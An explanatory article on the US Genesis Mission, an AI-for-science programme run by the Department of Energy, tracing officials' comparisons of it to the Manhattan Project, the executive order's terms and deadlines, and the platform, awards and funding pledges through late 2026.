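# The Genesis Mission and the US Government's Comparison of AI to the Manhattan Project

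## The Manhattan Project and Chris Wright's comparison in 2025

The Manhattan Project was the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In 2025 the US Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, repeatedly called artificial intelligence (AI) a second Manhattan Project. On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme led by Wright's Department of Energy (DOE) to speed up scientific research with AI. In the order, Trump compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

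Officials have compared different things to the Manhattan Project. Sometimes they mean AI itself, sometimes the race with China to develop it, and sometimes the work that federal laboratories do with AI companies.

### The wartime project

*We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) traces the project back to 1939, when Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about the military possibilities of uranium fission. The letter led to a small Uranium Committee, which achieved little for several years. Encouraging calculations from Britain then led the government to enlarge the work and hand it to the Army Corps of Engineers, under General Leslie Groves. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the weapon. The project had a single goal, and its leaders knew what would count as success.

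The project was driven by the fear that Germany would get a bomb first. This fear proved mistaken. German scientists explored the idea, but their government never committed the people or materials that a production programme would have needed. The project's leaders at first wanted a bomb to deter Germany from using one. As the work expanded, they came to assume that they would use the weapon whether or not the enemy had one, and their attention moved from Germany to Japan.

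The Manhattan Project's secrecy extended to its funding. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research for Roosevelt, warned the president that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Roosevelt paid for the early work out of discretionary funds. When members of Congress, including Senator Harry Truman, tried to look into the mysterious project that was using so much labour and material, officials turned them away. The administration later told a handful of legislators about the project so that they would approve further requests and keep their colleagues quiet. Bush had guessed that the project would cost $400 million, but the final cost was about $2 billion.

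At its peak in June 1944, the project employed around 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand. Most were not scientists, and most did not know what they were helping to make. About 80% of the money went to the plants at Hanford, Washington, and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which produced the plutonium and uranium for the bombs. Los Alamos, the part most people picture, received 4%. Wellerstein describes the project as a collaboration between the military, civilian government, industrial contractors and academic scientists, in which engineering and construction outweighed research. The project's secrecy weakened oversight and did not keep Soviet spies out.

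### Why an energy secretary reaches for it

After the war, Congress moved the bomb plants and laboratories from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Reorganisations in the 1970s moved most of them into the new Department of Energy (DOE), which still maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Rigzone's *USA Energy Sec Says We're at the Start of a New Manhattan* pointed out that DOE's website traces the department's origins to the Manhattan Project. DOE oversees 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which were founded during the war, and Sandia, in Albuquerque, which grew out of a wartime division of Los Alamos. An energy secretary who talks about the Manhattan Project is therefore talking about his own department's origins, often to its employees.

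The laboratories' current resources also support their claim to a role in AI. Oak Ridge houses Frontier, which in 2022 became the first supercomputer to pass a quintillion calculations per second, and the laboratories hold large stores of scientific data. Wright also had a personal attachment to Los Alamos, telling reporters that he had wanted to see it since he was 15.

The phrase was already common before Wright used it. Wellerstein searched Google Books and found that "a new Manhattan Project" and similar expressions were rare during the Cold War and spread only after the Soviet Union fell. By 2013 people were calling for Manhattan Projects on cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI),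 meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Wright's comparison three months later was much looser than the commission's, which called for one programme with one technical goal.

### Los Alamos and Albuquerque, February 2025

Wright first made the comparison on 24 February, three weeks into the job, during a tour of the laboratories. Speaking to reporters that evening outside Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos, he said the wartime project had come together in two and a half years, ended the war, saved tens of thousands of American lives and set the country up to win the Cold War. "AI is the next Manhattan Project," he said, then spoke of the need to win "the second Manhattan Project race". Laskey reported the remarks for the local paper in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As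 ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*.

One of those phrases compares the bomb project to a technology, which Wright called a very powerful new tool for defence, economics and science, and the other compares it to a contest, in which finishing second would be "equally harrowing". From either comparison, he concluded that Los Alamos and its sister laboratories would have to work at high speed and that someone would have to enable them to, but he did not say how. His tour of the site that day had included the plutonium facility and a report on the laboratory's partnership with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

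The next day, 25 February, Wright met the press at the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History in Albuquerque. "Now we have a second Manhattan Project coming," he said. He was again referring to the technology, specifically the fast pace of AI, according to Grover (2025). But he immediately added that the United States had to win "this war", then corrected this to "this competition".

This time Wright said much more about policy, mostly about electricity. He argued that AI was increasing demand for power, and that the country needed to generate more of it from many sources, including nuclear, while keeping the grid reliable and prices down. According to The Durango Herald, he blamed the nuclear industry's long stagnation partly on regulation that went beyond what human safety required, and said he wanted to remove it and give companies whatever "nudge" they needed to start building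 small modular reactors. His case for deregulation started from the AI race, but it didn't depend on AI resembling an atomic bomb. Wright also defended making more plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, at Los Alamos, which was the only topic at the press conference that literally continued the work of the 1940s.

Wright also published two texts that day, which differ on what the new Manhattan Project is. In the statement that opens the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization* (2025), he recalled the wartime project and said the country was again calling on its brilliant minds "to win the next race: AI", which he described as a "great power competition". In an opinion article for the Albuquerque Journal, which the department reprinted beneath the statement, he told the history at greater length, covering the fear of a Nazi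 bomb, Groves and Oppenheimer, and the "frantic, secret, patriotic effort" at Los Alamos. He again wrote that the nation was calling on its brightest minds, but the mission he gave them in that passage was affordable, reliable and secure energy technology, including nuclear power.

### Oak Ridge, 28 February

Wright made the most elaborate version of the comparison at the end of the week in Tennessee, where OpenAI and nine national laboratories were holding the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session". More than 1,000 DOE scientists spent a day trying out leading AI models on their own research problems, judging the answers and helping to improve future systems. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* also lists Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, among the participants. Wright attended with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and two Tennessee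 Republicans, Senator Bill Hagerty and Representative Chuck Fleischmann. Both legislators sit on the committees that write DOE's budget.

"We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," Wright said in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). He recalled how experts at Oak Ridge had joined innovators from around the country in the 1940s, and called the day's collaboration between laboratories and technology companies an important step. This gave the comparison a third meaning, a way of organising research, which is the closest to what the Genesis Mission later became. It has some historical basis, since industrial contractors were indispensable to the bomb. But the contractors in 1943 were working on the government's weapon, while in 2025 the government's scientists were trying out the companies' models. Brockman did not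 use the comparison in his statement. He spoke of putting OpenAI's technology into the hands of the country's top scientists, and described close work with the government as essential to AI's potential.

At the news conference, Wright again described AI as a race, this time with China as the opponent. He said China had "huge resources" and a massive focus on AI, and that without bold moves at home "we will lose Manhattan Project 2". China had taken Germany's place in the comparison. The practical announcement was again about power. WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, reported that DOE would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, chiefly to supply AI. Private firms were already at work on land that the bomb project had used. Kairos Power had broken ground on an experimental reactor at the site of a former uranium enrichment plant, and the year before, DOE had said it would turn over 920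 acres to Orano USA for a new enrichment complex.

### The comparison as a slogan

All three February audiences were in places that the Manhattan Project had created, where a visiting secretary could be expected to mention it. By May the comparison no longer depended on the setting. In a video posted on X on 20 May, Wright said that the country had to win the AI race as it had won the race to build the atomic bomb, and added, "This is Manhattan Project 2." Daily Kos, a left-wing site hostile to the administration, also quoted him as saying that if China got "a meaningful lead" in AI, the world would be a different place. In the quoted remarks, Wright compared only the two races and did not link the comparison to a particular policy.

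On 15 July, Wright shortened the comparison further in a post on X: "The AI race is the second Manhattan project." In Pittsburgh the same day, Trump announced $92 billion of new private investment in data centres and energy. According to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* (2025), the money was to come from 20 companies, including Google, the cloud computing firm CoreWeave and the investment firm Blackstone. Wright's post did not mention the investments, but they were an example of what a second Manhattan Project might look like in practice, with companies publicly spending their own money.

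### Who was to do the work

Wright was more consistent about the roles of government and business than about what he was comparing. At Oak Ridge he said that government had to "help enable the industry to run fast and hard" and should not obstruct it. In a March speech, which Daily Kos also quoted, he described AI as an energy-intensive manufacturing industry and said that "we" needed to "get out of the way". He did not propose in any of these statements that the government build its own frontier AI system, take over a company or put an official in charge of the field the way Groves had been in charge of the bomb project.

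Wright did give the government a role, which was to bring businesses together, rewrite the rules for reactors, make sure the grid grew, and open the laboratories to AI companies. DOE is well placed to do some of this. But these tasks mostly support other people's projects, and Wright left companies to decide what sort of AI to build and when it was finished. On this point, his comparison to the Manhattan Project was about how much was at stake and hardly at all about how the work would be managed.

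### After the Genesis Mission began

When Trump signed the order on 24 November 2025, Wright made a softer comparison. He said in a Department of Energy statement (2025) that from "the Manhattan Project to the Apollo mission", the nation's brightest minds and industries had answered when the nation needed them. In the longer text on the National Energy Technology Laboratory's website, he added that the United States was now "calling on them once again". Apollo was a civilian programme with a public budget and a landing on live television. Mentioned alongside it, the Manhattan Project comes across more as an example of large-scale national science than as a secret weapon built in fear of an enemy.

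At the AI+ Expo, a technology conference, in 2026, Wright argued for the mission by citing electricity supply, partnership with industry and the results he expected in fusion, materials and grid planning. The account in NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* does not mention the Manhattan Project. Some members of Congress went further than Wright's comparison. In April, they told him in the Office of Rep. Wittman's *Letter to Secretary Wright in Support of the Genesis Mission* (2026) that Genesis "goes well beyond the Manhattan Project and Apollo missions".

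The comparison was still in use within the executive branch on 21 July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), sent Trump a report on the future of American research. In the report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, Kratsios (2026) wrote that the country's greatest scientific advances, "from the Manhattan Project to the Apollo Program", had come when it matched its capabilities with the right institutions, and that Genesis was "the next chapter in that tradition". The report includes a March 2025 letter to Kratsios in which Trump credits the Manhattan Project with having "fueled the atomic era" but does not liken AI to it.

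Kratsios also compared spending. By his figures, American companies committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, which is more than the combined cost of the Manhattan Project and Apollo after inflation. He argued that because private capital was plentiful, the government should direct AI towards scientific problems worth solving, and that its central role was to "shape the arena rather than direct discovery". Wright had been making a similar argument since Oak Ridge.

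A day later, in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Kratsios repeated the line about the next chapter but referred to "national mobilizations" without naming any, and Wright praised the research projects that DOE had selected. By the mission's first anniversary, the mention of the Manhattan Project came from a journalist, Wilkinson (2026), who used it in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* to describe how lofty the goals had been at the launch. The mission's director, Darío Gil, told her that Genesis was "a decade-long endeavor" and that it could not reach the scale he wanted unless Congress adopted it as its own.

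## What the executive order of November 2025 says and orders

Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), mentions the Manhattan Project once, in its opening section. Trump wrote that the country's challenges required "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and he credited the project with helping to win World War II and providing a basis for DOE and its laboratories.

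This comparison is narrower than Wright's earlier ones. Trump said the country needed an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project, and he compared the two only in urgency and ambition. He did not claim that the Genesis Mission would match the Manhattan Project's budget, work in secret or put one commander in charge. Earlier in the same paragraph, he wrote about a race for "global technology dominance" in AI, which is easy to confuse with the effort he was comparing. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*, for example, reported that the order compared the race itself to the Manhattan Project.

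### The promises of launch day

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) said the mission would "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". That goal is not in the order, where Trump promised only to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" in research. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) also gave no number, and promised to "dramatically expand" the productivity of federal research rather than of American science as a whole.

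Darío Gil, whom Wright made director of the mission that day, later applied the goal to America's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). That total includes research that companies pay for and carry out, over which DOE has little control. Neither the order nor the launch release defines productivity or gives a starting figure to double. The order requires Wright to report each year on "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", but the number of publications would also rise if AI just made papers easier to write.

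The White House justified the mission by arguing that science had stalled. It said research budgets had soared since the 1990s, yet it now took more researchers to achieve the same results. *The Genesis Mission*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, agrees that research productivity has stalled worldwide but calls the reason unclear. Perhaps researchers have already made the easy discoveries and now need far more expensive instruments. AI can help them search faster, but they would still need funding for equipment such as a billion-dollar detector. Other observers blame weaker researchers or rigid boundaries between disciplines.

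Kratsios preferred to compare the mission to Apollo, calling it "the largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since the Apollo program" on a call with reporters. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) also names Apollo as the inspiration, and neither of the White House's launch-day texts mentions the Manhattan Project. Unlike Trump in the order, Kratsios was making a claim about the quantity of resources. Since the order brought no new money, his claim makes sense only as a count of what the government already had, including DOE's laboratories and roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff.

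Officials also gave different estimates of how much faster science would become. Kratsios said that AI would shorten discovery "from years to days or even hours". The White House promised weeks or months in its fact sheet, and the Department of Energy promises months on its programme website, *Genesis Mission*.

### How the Platform should work

The order centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which Wright must "establish and operate". Its six components are computing power, AI agents, computational tools, scientific foundation models, datasets, and equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*, pointed out that the plan resembled FASST, a 2024 initiative in which President Biden's DOE also promised to coordinate the laboratories' supercomputers and bring their datasets together.

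To see how the components fit together, suppose a team of scientists wants a strong permanent magnet that contains no rare-earth metals. They would start with the laboratories' decades of measurements on alloys, then add published results, a company's private records and synthetic data, which is produced by computer simulations. The order allows for all of these, within the limits of privacy, secrecy and intellectual property law.

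The team then uses a DOE supercomputer or a secure commercial cloud to train a foundation model for materials. This large AI model learns general patterns from the data, and scientists can adapt it to many tasks. Given the recipe for an alloy that nobody has made, it estimates how magnetic and heat-resistant the alloy would be. Some estimates will be wrong, so the team checks them with computational tools. Because a full physical simulation of one alloy might take a day, the team screens a million recipes with a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the simulation, and runs the full version on the best 200.

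An AI agent manages much of this work. An agent is a program that breaks a goal into steps, operates other software and uses the results to choose its next step. Here it picks 20 alloys worth making and sends instructions to a robotic laboratory, which weighs and mixes the powders, heats them and measures the samples overnight. Most of the 20 fail, but all the measurements go back into the dataset. The team then updates the model, and the agent chooses 20 more. Officials call this a "closed loop". After several rounds, the result is a recipe for an alloy with measured properties, which scientists can reproduce and a manufacturer can try to produce in quantity.

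Berkeley Lab is leading a real project like the example, in which a team of AI agents will propose materials, test them in the robotic A-Lab and refine their hypotheses after each cycle. Its researchers think this could speed up discovery a hundredfold, but they have not yet shown that it does. CSIS cites a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years.

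Connecting the components is harder because the laboratories use different networks and universities usually store their own data. To combine these sources, DOE needs legal agreements and trust as well as compatible software, and CSIS pointed out that no president can create those by executive order. DOE's answer to the technical problem is the American Science Cloud, a set of shared interfaces that give researchers access to computers, data and models at many sites. DOE's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) says the cloud is meant to make "complex infrastructure simple for users".

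The order contains security requirements for the Platform but no rules on how much an agent may do unsupervised. *Genesis Foster* (2026), a set of slides on Argonne National Laboratory's training website, includes a proposal for such rules from a Genesis Mission working meeting on agents. Under the proposal, an agent that searches the literature would need little more than a record of its actions, a spending cap and a list of permitted tools. An agent that operates physical equipment would need a fixed protocol, as few permissions as possible, independent monitoring and a kill switch. Agents would gain autonomy only as evidence of their reliability built up.

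### Who leads the mission

Trump divided the leadership between two officials. Wright is responsible for carrying out the mission within DOE and setting its priorities there. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. He does this through the National Science and Technology Council, which brings together the departments that do or fund research. Wright must also work with the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto, a post David Sacks held at the time, on partnerships with outside organisations such as AI companies.

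In its launch release, DOE described the mission as a national effort led by the department. In July 2026, when more than 15 agencies were taking part, the White House described it as "led by the White House" and said it "began at the Department of Energy". Both descriptions have some basis in the order.

### The deadlines

The deadlines are the most concrete sign of the urgency that Trump claimed. All of them run from 24 November 2025.

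| Deadline | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | 23 January 2026 | Wright submits a list of at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| Day 90 | 22 February 2026 | Wright identifies the computing, storage and networking resources available to the mission |
| Day 120 | 24 March 2026 | Wright identifies the first data and models, and plans how to bring in datasets from elsewhere |
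| Day 240 | 22 July 2026 | Wright reviews the robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI could direct |
| Day 270 | 21 August 2026 | Wright seeks to demonstrate an initial operating capability |
| One year | 24 November 2026 | Wright sends the president the first annual report |

The challenges had to cover six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. Kratsios then had 30 days to review the list and work with other agencies on a longer one. After that, Wright must update the list every year.

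Wright could meet most of these deadlines with a document. Only the day 270 deadline calls for a working system, and Wright only has to "seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability, meaning a first working version of the Platform, on at least one challenge, if there is money for it. The order sets no date for finishing the Platform. CSIS nevertheless considered the timetable aggressive, because people who can build scientific foundation models are scarce in government and expensive to hire, and budget cuts and departures had already strained DOE's workforce.

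### What an executive order cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to the president's own officials. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal force only if it rests on a power the president already has from the Constitution or Congress. A later president can usually revoke it, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, about a third of the way through the decade in which DOE wants to double scientific productivity.

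A president also needs Congress to provide money, because the Constitution forbids anyone to take it from the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that authorises spending from a public source for a stated purpose. This limit applies whatever other powers the president has, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025). Appropriations usually also limit how much an agency may spend and when, and the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit more than Congress has provided. Wright could therefore move money to the Genesis Mission only where existing appropriations left him a choice.

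Trump acknowledged the limit repeatedly. The phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears six times in the order, and section 7 adds a general clause to the same effect, as is routine in executive orders. One of the six uses applies to the demonstration on day 270. The other five apply to work that involves other agencies: adding their challenges to the list, using the Platform, connecting their data to it, offering grants or prizes, and setting up fellowships and apprenticeships. The phrase does not appear in the instructions to draw up DOE's first list, take the inventory or carry out the review, tasks that need little more than staff time.

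The day after the signing, McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that the order committed no funding. CSIS expected DOE to pay for the mission by redeploying existing resources, which would take funding from some research programmes and supercomputer time from some scientists. One obvious source of money was a budget law passed earlier in 2025, which had given DOE $150 million, available until September 2026, for work on "transformational artificial intelligence models". Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) noted in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, that the tasks in the order appeared to match that law, although Trump did not cite it.

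Sokhansanj and Arnold also concluded that the order directs only DOE to take specific actions, and they called the part on cooperation between agencies "more aspirational". The text largely supports them, although Kratsios also has duties, including the 30-day review. He is to convene agencies that are "relevant and interested", and those that take part are required to use the Platform only as far as their missions and budgets allow. Trump did not order any agency outside DOE to hand over a particular dataset or pay a particular sum. On this reading, the order lays the groundwork for a national system, and Congress, the other agencies and private companies would have to supply much of the rest.

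### What the order leaves open

The order does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Trump wrote that the mission would speed up both the development and use of AI, but the systems he described are research tools, such as models of particular scientific fields and agents that test hypotheses. The Genesis Mission therefore differs from the AGI programme that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had proposed a year earlier.

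Some later official descriptions of the mission use "superintelligence" where the order used "artificial intelligence", because on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to make that replacement in their own usage. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that the change left existing legal definitions alone for the time being, and Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. The Department of Energy (DOE) adopted the new term, and its *FACT SHEET* (2026), published on the mission's first anniversary, said that Trump had established the mission "to harness Super Intelligence (SI)". The order had not changed, and DOE was using the new term for the same technology that Trump had called AI in 2025.

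The order also requires Wright to set up procedures for vetting users and controlling their use of data, but it gives no deadline and does not settle who may use the Platform. The Department of Energy promises on its website to open parts of it to "qualified researchers, innovators, and companies", but does not explain what would qualify them. McKenzie reported that Gil and the physicist Kathryn Moler argued in Science the day after the launch that scientists who use AI must make their data, methods and code available for public scrutiny. That will be difficult wherever the Platform holds classified data or a company's secrets.

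The order also doesn't settle who owns inventions. If the imaginary team finds its magnet, the laboratory that ran the robots, the company that supplied private records and the developer of the AI agent might all claim a share. Trump told Wright to write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for discoveries from "AI-directed experiments", and again set no date.

Access to the Platform affects safety as well as commerce. Sokhansanj and Arnold warned that AI and automated laboratories could make it easier to alter dangerous pathogens, and that the government had not finished revising its biosafety rules when the mission began. Federal rules clearly cover research that the government funds, but it is less clear what rules would apply to a private scientist who took a model or dataset from the Platform and ran experiments in their own laboratory.

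## What had been built and funded by late 2026

By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had a published list of problems, a first version of the Platform and nearly 300 research teams. Technology companies had promised it billions of dollars' worth of computing. Congress had not yet passed a 2027 budget for it.

### The deadlines

Wright had until 23 January 2026 to submit at least 20 challenges. DOE published a list of 26 on 12 February, as Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*. That was 20 days after the deadline, but Kratsios had 30 days to review the list, so Wright may well have submitted it on time. According to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026), the challenges included building nuclear plants faster, digitising old nuclear records, and creating digital twins for fusion research. A digital twin is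 a computer simulation that engineers keep matched to a real machine.

At a summit in Washington on 22 July, Gil raised the number of challenges to 33. Some of the additions were parts of existing challenges, and others were new. The White House listed one on searching more than 150 petabytes of NASA data and another on using AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components.

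Officials could complete the tasks due by days 90, 120 and 240 inside the government. Department of Energy (2026) slides dated 27 March, three days after day 120, show that an expert group was still devising the plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. The order had set no date for that plan.

DOE demonstrated the Platform at the July summit, 30 days before the deadline. After several delays, the audience watched a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some attendees, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). In the video, a researcher signs in once with their institution's account and picks an AI model from a menu. The Platform then issues a key, a code that lets the researcher's software use the model without a separate purchase. DOE also promised access to simulation agents and laboratory datasets, and users will be able to connect their own tools.

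Creating a single sign-on for all the laboratories was an achievement. Georgia Tourassi, who oversees computing at Oak Ridge, said her colleagues had spent months on the technical and administrative work. But the order also called for a demonstration on at least one national challenge, and FedScoop did not report one. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, told the audience that DOE had "a platform with a capital 'P'", while the director of Savannah River National Laboratory was looking forward to using it "as it emerges". Signing in and choosing a model is also far short of the closed loop of models and robots that the order describes.

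The last deadline was 24 November 2026, when Wright's first annual report to the president was due. DOE published its anniversary fact sheet for the public that day, but the fact sheet is not the report that the order requires.

### Five sums that do not add up

Officials have attached several large figures to the mission. They overlap, and they count different things.

| Date | Sum | What it consists of |
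|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $265 million | Money in a budget law: $150 million for DOE's AI models and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency |
| December 2025 | Over $320 million | DOE awards, mostly to national laboratories, paid for partly by the budget law |
| March 2026 | $293 million | A DOE competition for research teams |
| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Pledges by federal agencies |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies |

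Congress provided the first money four months before the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that $150 million was for work towards self-improving AI models for science, mainly by cleaning and preparing data. Another $115 million went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to speed up its work with AI.

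DOE announced the December awards 16 days after Trump signed the order. They included $40 million for the American Science Cloud and $30 million for a group led by Argonne National Laboratory to build AI models for use across several sciences. An agency can rarely design, advertise and judge a programme of that size in 16 days, and Zhang noted that DOE had opened some of the awards to applicants in 2024. At least part of the $320 million therefore went to older work under a new name. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) attributes the funding to the budget law and "other DOE appropriations".

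The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that most of the money for the December awards and the 2026 competition came from DOE's regular annual budget or from funds that the laboratories set aside for their own research.

### The competition

DOE opened the competition on 17 March 2026, with 21 research areas and a deadline six weeks later, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). Small teams could apply for nine-month Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000. Larger teams could apply for Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years, and had to include an industry partner. Gil said more than 5,000 proposals came in, a record for the department, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*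 (2026).

In July, DOE chose 278 of them, or about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Although companies lead few projects, they account for 157 of the 342 institutions involved, more than any other group. The department said that selection did not commit it to pay, since it still had to negotiate terms with each team and could withdraw.

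FedScoop put the July awards at $250 million. One project accounts for $60 million, which leaves an average of just under $700,000 for each of the others. Most of the 278 projects are therefore small, short trials of an idea.

On 8 October, DOE added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million and six more Phase I projects. It gave the new total as 297, although adding these 18 projects to the earlier 278 makes 296. The July and October awards together come to about $409 million, well over the $293 million DOE had advertised. Some of this money may depend on future budgets, because Phase II projects run for three years. DOE also announced $96 million for early-career researchers, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

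The Department of Energy's October announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), describes the projects as "Super Intelligence for science". The phrase refers to fairly specialised tools. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin of its experimental fusion device, SPARC. A team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold for AI models to learn from. Other teams will work on geothermal reservoirs, enzymes, microchips for extreme conditions and the control of particle accelerators. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, announced the same month, is a separate task force.

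### Prometheus, the largest project

The $60 million award went to Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory to speed up nuclear power. That is four times the advertised maximum for a Phase II award. According to Nuclear News, the team aims to halve the time needed to develop a reactor and the cost of running one.

Prometheus covers a reactor's design, licensing, manufacturing, construction and operation. The team also plans to use AI in making fuel and managing decades of nuclear documents. People will stay "in the loop", checking or approving the AI's work. Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) lists 32 partners, including the laboratories at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Sandia and the reactor developers X-energy, TerraPower and Oklo. Nuclear Engineering International adds the technology companies Nvidia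 and Amazon Web Services.

Prometheus began before the competition. Its partners had already worked together for nine months as a "seed team" when they received the award. They plan to offer the finished software by subscription through the American Science Cloud and commercial clouds.

Industry is to contribute over $200 million to Prometheus, of which $30 million is cash. Idaho National Laboratory's announcement listed the two amounts separately, as shared costs and capital, but the laboratory explains in its answers to common questions that the $200 million includes the $30 million, along with computers, software, data and other in-kind help. The government is to contribute $60 million, about twice as much cash as industry. That money is "subject to appropriations", so Congress has to keep providing it over the three years.

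Outsiders could check whether the team has halved development time, provided it says which reactors it is comparing with, but they will have to wait years to do so. AI can fairly quickly shorten the drafting of a licence application, but regulators still have to approve the design and the reactor still has to be built.

### The agencies' $5 billion

On 22 July, Kratsios said that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, the largest figure announced. The White House put the number of agencies at more than 15, while FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) counted 20.

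The White House gave no breakdown, but several agencies named their own sums:

- The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and over $1.3 billion in 2027, according to GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (2026). One of its projects is a computing system for biosecurity, built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.
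- The National Science Foundation (NSF) promised about $400 million over four years for 20 automated laboratories, $83 million for data centres and services, and up to $100 million for datasets that AI can use, according to Skinner (2026).
- NASA's administrator estimated that the agency would contribute over $100 million over the next few years, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics.

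These total about $2.2 billion, or about $2.4 billion with DOE's own July awards. More than half of the $5 billion therefore has no published explanation.

Little of the $5 billion looks like new money. Kratsios told a House committee the same day that it would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. He also said that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. The largest sum any agency named, the Defense Department's $1.3 billion, was for a fiscal year whose budget Congress had not passed. The published figures do not allow an exact split between new and existing money, but the $5 billion is best understood as a plan for using budgets that agencies already have or hope to get. Dahlkamp (2026), in *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*, likewise described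 it as part of a wider push to steer federal science funding towards AI.

Skinner reported that the 278 research teams would share "up to $5 billion", but they were actually competing for DOE's $293 million.

### What the companies contributed

DOE first signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. In February 2026 it set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies, laboratories and charities form working groups and offer resources. By July, the consortium included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA sites and 41 outside organisations, and DOE was opening it to universities. In November, Gil told Wilkinson that about 70 organisations were participating.

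Anthropic was among the first collaborators, but in March FedScoop noticed that DOE's website no longer listed it. The company had entered a dispute with the Defense Department in late February, and on Trump's instructions DOE was reviewing its use of Anthropic's technology. By October, Anthropic was contributing to the consortium again.

The Department of Energy (2026) first valued partners' support in July, at more than $800 million in computing credits, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding. In October, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. In November, Wilkinson put industry's total at $2.5 billion, which suggests that the October figure included most of the July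 support.

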